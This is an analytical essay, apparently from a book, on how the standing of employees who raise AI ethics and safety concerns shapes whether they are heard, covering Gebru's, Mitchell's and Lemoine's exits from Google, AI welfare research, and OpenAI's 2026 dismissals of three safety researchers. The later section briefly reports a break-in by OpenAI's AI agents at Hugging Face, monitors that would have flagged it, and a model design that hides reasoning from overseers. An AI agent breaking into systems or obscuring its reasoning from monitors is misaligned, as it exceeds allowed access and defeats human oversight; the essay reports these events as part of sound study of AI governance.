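Technical reputation is the most obvious source of standing. Timnit Gebru had built a strong reputation before she joined Google in 2018 to help lead its Ethical AI team. She and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, had shown that commercial software for detecting gender from photographs was nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. They had tested software from IBM and Microsoft, Gebru's employer at the time, and both companies issued contrite statements, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021).

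Rank also affects whether an objection is heard. Google grades its staff by level, and Gebru told colleagues in an email that "the only things that mean anything at Google are levels" (printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*). She had complained to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, that a man with less experience had joined at a higher level than hers. Google promoted her, and Dean said the hiring committee had not seen all of her résumé, an explanation she doubted. If someone's level is wrong, a manager who simply defers to rank will give their objections the wrong weight without knowing it.

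A job title can determine who is entitled to speak, as when Google's spokesman said that Lemoine was a software engineer and not an ethicist. Closeness to the product can also determine this. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics.

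Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, thought that social group also affected who attended meetings. She compared her chance of being left out of a meeting she should have attended with a male colleague's chance of being invited. The comparison is sensible, but Simonite's article gives no figures for it.

A warning is more likely to be sound if the person giving it has a good record on the same subject or first-hand knowledge of the product. Rank is weaker evidence, because firms promote people for many things besides being right about harm. A person's race, sex or religion is almost no guide to whether a model is faulty, although it may affect what that person has had the chance to notice.

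It can be hard to tell which source is at work. In the summer of 2020, a man wrote enthusiastically about a new text generator on a Google mailing list. Gebru replied by sharing a warning from a prominent woman in the field that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language. When other researchers answered the first message and ignored hers, she objected, and a heated argument followed. One colleague told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that people had begun to avoid certain technical topics around her. Gebru thought the argument had been productive. Both may be right. People who get no answer tend to speak more forcefully, which gives others a reason to keep ignoring them.

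### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credit than the speaker deserves. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. The jury's prejudice wrongs Robinson as a person capable of knowing things and also leads the jury to the wrong verdict.

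Fricker was mostly concerned with prejudice about social identity, because it affects people in many parts of life. But she also considered journal referees who are dogmatically prejudiced against a particular research method. She did not count an honest mistake about someone's reliability as testimonial injustice.

To establish testimonial injustice in a firm, an investigator would have to show that a reviewer gave a concern less credit than the evidence and the speaker's record justified, and that prejudice was the cause. A manager who fully believes a warning but suppresses it to protect a launch may be doing something worse, but it isn't testimonial injustice, because the manager gave the speaker full credit.

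The evidence for Lemoine's claim about sentience was so weak that prejudice could hardly have made people believe it less than they should have. The laughter and the questions about his sanity may still have come from prejudice.

A firm could test for a general pattern of bias by showing the same memo to 200 reviewers, telling half that a man wrote it and half that a woman with the same level and title did. If 45 of the 100 reviewers who were told a man wrote it recommended an investigation, but only 30 of the other 100 did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 100. The result would show that these reviewers were biased as a group, but it wouldn't prove that bias decided any particular case.

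### How ethics workers get things done

Even people whom a firm hires to raise concerns may have little authority. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people most afraid of their employers are therefore probably missing. (One of the four researchers worked at Google.)

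The study is about *decoupling*, a term from sociology for a gap between what an organisation announces and what happens. A firm may publish principles that its staff ignore, or its staff may follow a procedure that does not achieve its purpose. Most of the engineers and product managers the ethics workers dealt with said they were happy to help, but difficulty arose when a recommendation threatened a launch. "No VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way," said one former ethics worker.

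Siva (a pseudonym), a director at a large technology company, told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but an ethics team can't have much standing with product managers who don't know it exists.

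Without authority, ethics workers relied on personal influence. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out whose opinion carried weight on a team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Ayesha described having to message engineers often enough to get a response but not so often that she annoyed them.

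These methods sometimes worked, but the results depended on personalities. Ethics workers put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, so the products whose makers cared least about harm may have received the least scrutiny. Kate's approach works only when the harm makes the product worse for its buyers. Reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

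When standing depends on one person's relationships, that person also bears the risk. Dave had started the ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch. He would have had to tell people far senior to him to cancel it, with no protection if they objected. Ayesha, a Black woman, said the people who cared most about the work often came from groups that had experienced discrimination, and many participants thought such people faced more pressure. Ali and colleagues conclude that the risks may be especially high for them. The interviews are evidence that ethics workers believe this, but the study did not compare what happened to different groups after they objected. Many participants cited Gebru's departure from Google as evidence, so her case had helped create the fear the researchers recorded.

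A few participants worked at companies with a more formal system. Every new product went through an impact assessment at the start, and any "sensitive use" went automatically to a committee for approval. This particularly helps people with low standing, because the review happens without them having to ask for it.

### The paper that cost Gebru her job

Gebru and Mitchell's team of about a dozen had some influence at Google. After one member had a quiet talk with an engineer, Gmail's suggested replies stopped using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for approved media customers, although competitors sold less restricted services.

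In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and three others from the team wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with Emily Bender and a graduate student. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft's main points, which were that large language models use a great deal of energy, learn from too much text for anyone to check, draw research away from better methods, and can deceive people with their fluency. The draft reported no new experiments and cited 128 earlier works. One academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

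Google's leaders knew the paper was coming. In October Dean praised Gebru in her annual review and suggested that she help other teams make language software consistent with the company's AI Principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that he would learn from reading it.

In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive who ranked between Dean and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper, and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her. By Gebru's account, the criticisms were that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually", and the document listed no specific changes to make. Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper.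 The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would comply.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. In the second, sent to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment at once, saying the second email was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

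Google says Gebru resigned, and she says Google fired her. She had offered to leave, but on conditions and at a later date. Google refused the conditions and chose the date without discussing it with her, which most people would call a dismissal.

Dean defended the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers from several departments then found that it did not meet Google's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that Gebru had demanded to know the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted.

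Gebru said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. Her team said that Google had approved numerous papers without two weeks' notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean himself said that somebody at Google had approved the paper for submission, so the late notice was not only the authors' fault.

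Dean did have a serious scientific objection. According to *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), he told a staff meeting that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He presumably meant an estimate that one way of developing a language model would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars in their lifetimes. If he was right, the true figure was about 3 tonnes. Gebru defended the citation and pointed out that many other institutions had used the same source. But even a bad error in one estimate is normally a reason to correct the paper. The draft also mentioned some research on efficiency, and the conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

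The process did poorly on the five tests of a fair hearing. Gebru could not judge the reviewers' competence or independence because she did not know who they were. She heard their reasons read aloud, got no reply to her response and had nobody to appeal to. The reasons the process was poor are less clear. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance as it got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected rival responsible-AI teams of defending their territory.

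The best evidence that Gebru's standing mattered comes from Google, which told Simonite that managers had not been more open with her partly because they feared she would spread their feedback around the company. Other researchers said that authors could usually work through managers' objections. So Google apparently gave her a worse review process because of who she was. That could have been prejudice, as she believed, or a reaction to her earlier disputes with management, some of which were themselves about prejudice.

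The case of Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, is partly comparable. He had also co-written a paper on the risks of language models, and company lawyers changed "dangers" to "risks" in it and deleted references to Google's technology. (Google said the lawyers were correcting legal terms.) In February 2021 he called the edits "deeply insidious" in an email to hundreds of colleagues. Neither Simonite nor Dastin and Dave report that Google punished him. This fits Gebru's claim that Google treated her differently because of her identity. But Carlini's email, as these reporters describe it, contained no threat to leave, and he wrote it two months after the uproar over Gebru, when another dismissal would have been very damaging to Google.

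### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), she warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked sound research for reasons unrelated to its quality. She also wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory.

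Google's security system detected the activity and locked Mitchell's account in January 2021, and the company dismissed her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that a review confirmed "multiple violations" of Google's code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. According to *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal. Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) reports that when Google locked her out, her union said it was concerned about retaliation.

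Both accounts could be true. Mitchell could have broken the data rules while collecting evidence of discrimination, and Google could have enforced them more strictly because of what she was collecting. An independent reviewer would need to see the files. If they were mostly her own notes about how colleagues had treated her, dismissal looks harsh, but copying unrelated business plans would be much more serious.

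### What Google changed

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised in December 2020 for the doubts Gebru's departure had caused. Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020) quotes her reply, "I see no plans for accountability." The following February, Google put ten teams working on responsible AI and related subjects under Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice-presidents. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and NDTV reported that Google would start grading executives on diversity goals. According to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*, the personnel department would review "sensitive" departures and the company would more than double its employee-retention staff.

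These measures mostly concerned hiring and departures. Google also promised clearer rules for research and a questionnaire to guide authors through reviews, which met part of Gebru's demand for a more open process. But a source at the company told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would also need more input from lawyers and product teams. That change would give people with a commercial interest in the outcome more say in the reviews. Bengio left for Apple, and some researchers feared closer policing of their work.

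### Expertise did not protect them

Gebru and Mitchell were recognised experts on the subject of their paper, while Lemoine had no comparable record on consciousness. All three lost their jobs at Google within 20 months of each other, so expertise was not enough to protect an objector there. Lemoine's lack of expertise also cannot fully explain his dismissal, since Google said it dismissed both him and Mitchell for breaching its data rules.

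The three cases can't show that expertise makes no difference. They are famous because they ended in dismissal, and experts who objected and kept their jobs rarely make the news. If 1,000 experts and 100 non-experts raised concerns and ten in each group lost their jobs, newspapers would report equal numbers of dismissals, although the non-experts' risk was ten times as high. A fair estimate would require a count of everyone who objected, which Google has not published.

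Expertise made a clearer difference to how other people responded. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, nine members of Congress wrote to Pichai, and the organisers of a leading conference dropped Google as a sponsor. When Lemoine emailed 200 colleagues about LaMDA, nobody replied. Gebru's supporters had other reasons to sign, including her race, her work for Black researchers and how she lost her job. Still, colleagues who trusted her judgement could defend her paper without checking every citation, and almost nobody could defend Lemoine's claim that way.

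### How a subject gains standing

The subject of a concern has standing, as does the person who raises it. When researchers held the first workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014, "people thought it was silly to work on this", one of its founders told Simonite. By 2016 the event filled a hall at New York University's law school, with Google and Microsoft as sponsors, and both firms were hiring specialists. By then, an engineer who suspected that a model was unfair had someone to ask, published methods for checking, and a name for the problem that colleagues recognised.

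Concern for the welfare of AI systems has followed a similar course since 2022, when Lemoine drew ridicule for suggesting that Google might be wronging LaMDA. In 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, whom 80,000 Hours described as the first full-time employee at any major AI company to focus on the subject. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* noted that Google DeepMind had recently advertised for a scientist to study questions including machine consciousness. In 2025 Anthropic started a research programme on "model welfare". According to *Digital minds in 2025*, the company also arranged an outside welfare assessment of a model and introduced a "bail button" for signs of distress.

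By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had all hired experts in psychology, ethics and philosophy for such work, according to the Financial Times' *Top AI labs expand research into machine 'consciousness'*. DeepMind's recruits included Henry Shevlin, a philosopher from Cambridge. Some of this work is reflected in the rules for customers. Elgan (2026) reports in *Is AI conscious?* that from 12 November Anthropic prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its model Claude, though only in extreme cases.

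In a statement quoted by Futurism, Anthropic said it remained "deeply uncertain" about whether AI systems have feelings but thought the question serious enough to study carefully. The introduction to Lemoine's 2022 document was almost as cautious. His suggestion that the question deserved study led to a dismissive review when he made it as one engineer, but a company can now make the same suggestion in a press statement and hire people to pursue it, without anyone having settled the question.

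Specialists also find narrower questions that they can test. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured whether five AI models behaved as if they cared about the welfare of other models. In one setting, they tested whether a model supported another that expressed distress. The researchers call it "uncertain and contested" whether models have welfare interests at all, but their measurements do not depend on the answer. A study like this is much easier for a firm to accept than an interview intended to prove that its product is a person.

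Hiring is probably only part of the explanation. Models have become far more capable since 2022, and well-known philosophers, including David Chalmers, have argued that AI systems could soon deserve moral consideration. Firms may have hired specialists because the subject had already become respectable. The hiring then adds to that respectability, because a company that employs philosophers to study a question can't easily dismiss it as absurd when an engineer raises it.

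The new standing does not mean Lemoine was right about LaMDA, and it may not last. Google hired leading critics of AI and then lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team in less than three months. Specialists can also become gatekeepers if managers treat everyone outside the welfare team as unqualified to comment.

Standing also varies between firms. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) that AIs "are not conscious" and that training them to think they might be would make them harder to control. An engineer with Lemoine's worry could take it to a research team at Anthropic, but raising it at Microsoft would mean contradicting the head of the division.

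## Dismissals, resignations and their effect on those who stay

Gebru, Mitchell and Lemoine all raised concerns at Google, and all three lost their jobs for what the company said were other reasons. OpenAI has since had several similar disputes, in which it dismissed an employee who had criticised the company and said the employee had broken its rules. The stated reason in such cases may be true or a pretext. Colleagues usually can't tell which, but they still have to decide how much to say in future.

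### Telling retaliation from a justified dismissal

*Retaliation* is harm to an employee's job or prospects because that employee raised a concern. It is hard to identify mainly because some critics will lose their jobs for unrelated reasons. Suppose a firm dismisses 1 in 200 employees a year for mishandling information, and 400 of its employees have criticised its safety work. Even if criticism has no effect on who is dismissed, the firm will dismiss about two of the critics each year. If it dismisses eight, about six of those dismissals need another explanation, but we can't tell from the total which six they are.

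Judging a single dismissal therefore takes evidence about that case. Five things are especially useful to know:

1. How soon the dismissal followed the concern, and how long the firm had known about the alleged breach.
2. What happened to employees who did the same thing but had never criticised the firm.
3. Whether the rule was clear before the employee broke it.
4. Whether the firm gave specific reasons in writing at the time, before it knew what its critics would argue.
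5. Whether somebody independent of the managers involved reviewed the decision.

The best evidence of whether a company dismissed someone for criticising it is usually how it treated other employees who broke the same rule. Suppose 50 people broke a rule in one year, ten of whom had criticised the company, and the company dismissed three of the 50, all critics. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance of that would be about 1 in 160. However, only the company would know who the other 47 were. A reviewer would also need to read the files, because the critics' breaches might have been more serious.

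If a firm enforces a rule only when a critic breaks it, the firm is retaliating, even though the critic did break the rule.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also let in two outside organisations for six days: METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

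All three researchers had recently posted about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes Balesni's post of 10 September, in which he put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned about rushing towards AI that improves itself.

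OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal gave more detail, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. OpenAI suspected a leak after an article in early September described Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time,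 and that the security team reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the chats.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October by publishing a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each described their conduct, and they wrote more about their dismissals on X.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
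|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models' reasoning; METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough) | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
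| Balesni | Tested models for misaligned behaviour; worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning monitorable | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

They denied being the source of the article about Astra and said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also argued that the rules had changed without notice. They wrote that the investigation of the break-in had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, everyone still at OpenAI had to guess what could get them dismissed.

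OpenAI responded the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the violations were.

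### How strong the case for retaliation is

OpenAI dismissed the three within about three weeks of their public criticism, which looks bad for the company. But the article that reportedly set off the leak inquiry appeared on 1 September, before the posts that The Straits Times quotes. An inquiry that started then could easily have ended on 1 October regardless of what the three wrote in between. Public criticism was also common at OpenAI, where nearly 400 employees had signed a petition on slowing AI development, and the company did not dismiss them all.

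The facts better fit a narrower suspicion, that OpenAI objected to how closely these three worked with outsiders, which is roughly what Korbak and Balesni say it told them. The company had a good reason to dismiss them if they were giving away model designs, but if they were giving evaluators an accurate picture of a safety failure, it dismissed them for doing something close to raising a concern. Whether the dismissals were justified depends largely on what they shared, which neither side has made public in any detail.

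The best comparison for these three would be colleagues who also used disappearing messages or talked informally to METR and Redwood. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they also destroy evidence that could clear the person who used them. A phone search may turn up a breach of information policy by someone who had nothing to do with the original leak. If half the staff who work with outsiders would fail such a search, failing it does very little to explain why these three lost their jobs.

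The two sides contradict each other on whether the rules were clear, though both could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled policy on what staff could tell an investigator whom the company had invited in. It could do much to settle this by publishing the policy as it stood in August, which would reveal no secrets. The rule Wang broke seems simpler, since most employees know not to read an executive's email. But if her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her for an accident she reported herself, which gives other staff less reason to report their own.

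Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The three also wrote that they were rumoured inside the company to have shared a board-level memo, but that nobody had put this allegation to them. A firm often has good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, such as the employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but these don't explain withholding the details from the three themselves, who must already know any secret they shared.

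OpenAI's public explanations have also changed in emphasis. The Straits Times reported that the company's first account included work involving an outside evaluator. A week later, according to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. American courts sometimes treat a shifting explanation as evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. OpenAI's statements could all describe parts of one list of violations, but nobody outside the company can check this without seeing the list.

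OpenAI's own security team carried out the inquiry, and the company has not described any independent review of the result. The available evidence supports the complaint about procedure, because the researchers gave specific accounts and OpenAI answered them only in general terms, but it doesn't establish retaliation.

### Congress, regulators and the outside evaluators

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and asked for answers by 13 November, though such a letter cannot legally compel a reply.

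The lawmakers also raised an earlier warning. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees spoke up and received a reason, but the decision stayed the same. The warning was probably sound. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. (A monitor that engineers build after an incident has an advantage in detecting that incident, so the same system might have given less notice in July.)

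The researchers probably have little legal protection for what they told outsiders. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who wrote that Californian law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to the press or private organisations. He thought the law probably shouldn't cover those disclosures, but added that this did not make the dismissals right. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission had both opened inquiries by then, but these concerned AI incidents and safety practices, not the dismissals.

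Critics said the dismissals showed that voluntary oversight doesn't work. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch et al. (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had signed a voluntary accord at the White House two days earlier. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI had therefore promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, and OpenAI can reply that it promised to share what the company approves, not to let each employee decide what to share. But evaluators who see only what the company approves may miss what it would prefer to hide.

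Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

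Agreements with assessors also don't cover what employees may say. The three had asked OpenAI to set this out. A usable rule would specify the outside contacts, the channels for talking to them, the kinds of information that need approval first, and whom to ask when in doubt.

### The argument from trust

OpenAI defended the dismissals partly by arguing that its work needs "a high degree of trust", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This argument is serious because the designs of leading models are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room that executives used. A company in that position can't wait for proof of damage before acting on a suspected leak.

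Secrecy can also make AI safer. If Astra's design does make a model more capable and harder to monitor, a leak of the details would help other companies build similar models. Safety staff also depend on confidentiality, because executives who expect them to leak what is said in meetings will stop inviting them. Safety staff would then hear of problems later, or not at all.

Korbak and colleagues also wrote that safety work needs "high-trust, high-bandwidth" contact among researchers and with outside experts, and that sudden dismissals destroy that contact. An outside expert may recognise a danger that the company's own staff have missed, but only if someone can describe the system in enough detail.

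Trust is a poor standard for deciding whether to dismiss someone, because what it requires isn't written down. A manager can lose trust in an employee for leaking designs or for repeatedly objecting to a launch, and may not be able to tell which of these caused the distrust. A firm that suspects a minor breach can restrict the employee's access or issue a warning while it investigates, and can let an outsider with a duty of confidentiality examine the evidence. OpenAI already plans to let assessors study its systems, so it can hardly argue that its secrets are too sensitive for any outsider to see.

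The argument therefore justifies strict rules on information and the dismissal of someone who knowingly gives away model designs, but not leaving the rules vague or the reasons unwritten.

### Other dismissals with a disputed cause

OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about poor security at the company, gave it to the board after a major security incident, and received a reprimand from OpenAI for doing so. He said the company then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document that contained nothing secret. OpenAI later told the New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to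 his departure.

A company that twice dismisses safety researchers for leaking may be using the accusation as a pretext. But safety researchers may also break confidentiality rules more often than other staff, because many have worked at outside organisations, as Balesni did, and researchers normally ask outsiders to check their reasoning. In that case, an honest firm with strict rules would dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers. Comparing them with other employees who shared similarly sensitive documents would help show which explanation is right.

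In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI told her she was being dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

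Her case is harder for outsiders to judge than a dispute about leaks. If a colleague complained, he was also entitled to a fair hearing and some privacy, so OpenAI had a reason to say little. The best evidence would be how the company handled similar complaints against executives who had not opposed a product. The timing alone is weak evidence, because people who run product policy at an AI company probably object to something most months.

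A lawsuit can produce evidence that a firm would not volunteer, because each side can demand documents from the other. A former engineer at xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, went to court in June 2026. Such cases can take years, and many end in private settlements that don't tell the public who was right.

### What a resignation achieves

Employees who resign over a concern avoid a dispute about why they left. They can also be more persuasive than colleagues who stay, because few people would give up a well-paid job over a danger they didn't believe in.

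The best-known resignations over AI safety came at OpenAI in May 2024, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left within the same week. They had led a team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team, and within two weeks the board had created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman.

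The committee may have been a response to the resignations, although OpenAI was also about to train a new model and might have wanted one anyway. It later became a separate board committee without Altman, and Korbak and colleagues addressed their 2026 letter to it, among other groups. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, so his leaving OpenAI did not deprive the field of his expertise.

Others left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune in August that its staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. He thought those who left had given up one by one. The figures are a critic's estimate, and some people may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a better job offer.

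A loss on that scale could make a group much less likely to notice problems. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of spotting a subtle fault, independently of the others. The chance that nobody spots it is about 4% with 30 people and about 19% with 16. New recruits can bring the group back to its former size, but they won't know which tests the company skipped last year or which executive promised to restore them.

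The people who resign over safety tend to be the ones who care about it most, like the railway customers Hirschman described. Those who remain are therefore less concerned on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. People who resign can also no longer threaten to leave, so afterwards they can put pressure on managers only through publicity or a change in the law.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was widely publicized. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, warned that the leading AI companies were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in had contributed to his decision and that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. He objected to the race itself, which no single manager could have fixed, and moving to another leading developer would not have helped, as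 he had already worked at two.

His departure also seems to have encouraged others to speak. Wang's post about self-improving AI was a reply to it, and Balesni's was one of several similar statements by AI employees at the time. On 12 September Altman promised evaluators more access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. The break-in had already put both companies under pressure, so it is impossible to say how much his resignation added. It probably had more influence because many people in the industry already agreed with him and were waiting for someone to speak out first.

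### The chilling effect

A *chilling effect* is remaining staff's reluctance to speak after they see what happened to someone who did. Wang described it in a post that NPR quoted: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and that rumours about the dismissals were making the fear worse.

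Dismissals can make the remaining staff afraid to speak whether or not the firm retaliated, because staff respond to what they believe, and a justified dismissal with a secret reason may look the same to them as an unjust one. If the engineer who stood to lose $350,000 in shares and salary raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% after three colleagues are dismissed, her expected cost of speaking triples to $52,500. It will stay there until something persuades her that her case is different.

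When a firm dismisses employees for leaking, a clear explanation could keep those who stay from becoming afraid to talk to outsiders. Suppose that 100 employees talk regularly to outside evaluators and that five of them pass on material they shouldn't. If the firm dismisses some of the five and tells everyone which rule they broke, the other 95 can carry on as before. If it says only that it lost trust in them, everyone who stays has a reason to hold back. The firm might then stop the five from leaking but lose half the useful conversations that the other 95 were having.

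The evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI consists of statements by people with a stake in the dispute. The three had just lost their jobs, although they presumably still had friends at the company. The research leader's memo, in contrast, was meant to reassure staff. Some of the fear is also much older. In June 2024 Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, credited the company with changing its exit contracts but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. A survey taken only after October 2026 could not measure how much of the fear was new.

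The effects of a dismissal or resignation can probably spread to other companies, since many of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru's case. This shows that they remember the case, but it doesn't show how many concerns they kept to themselves because of it.

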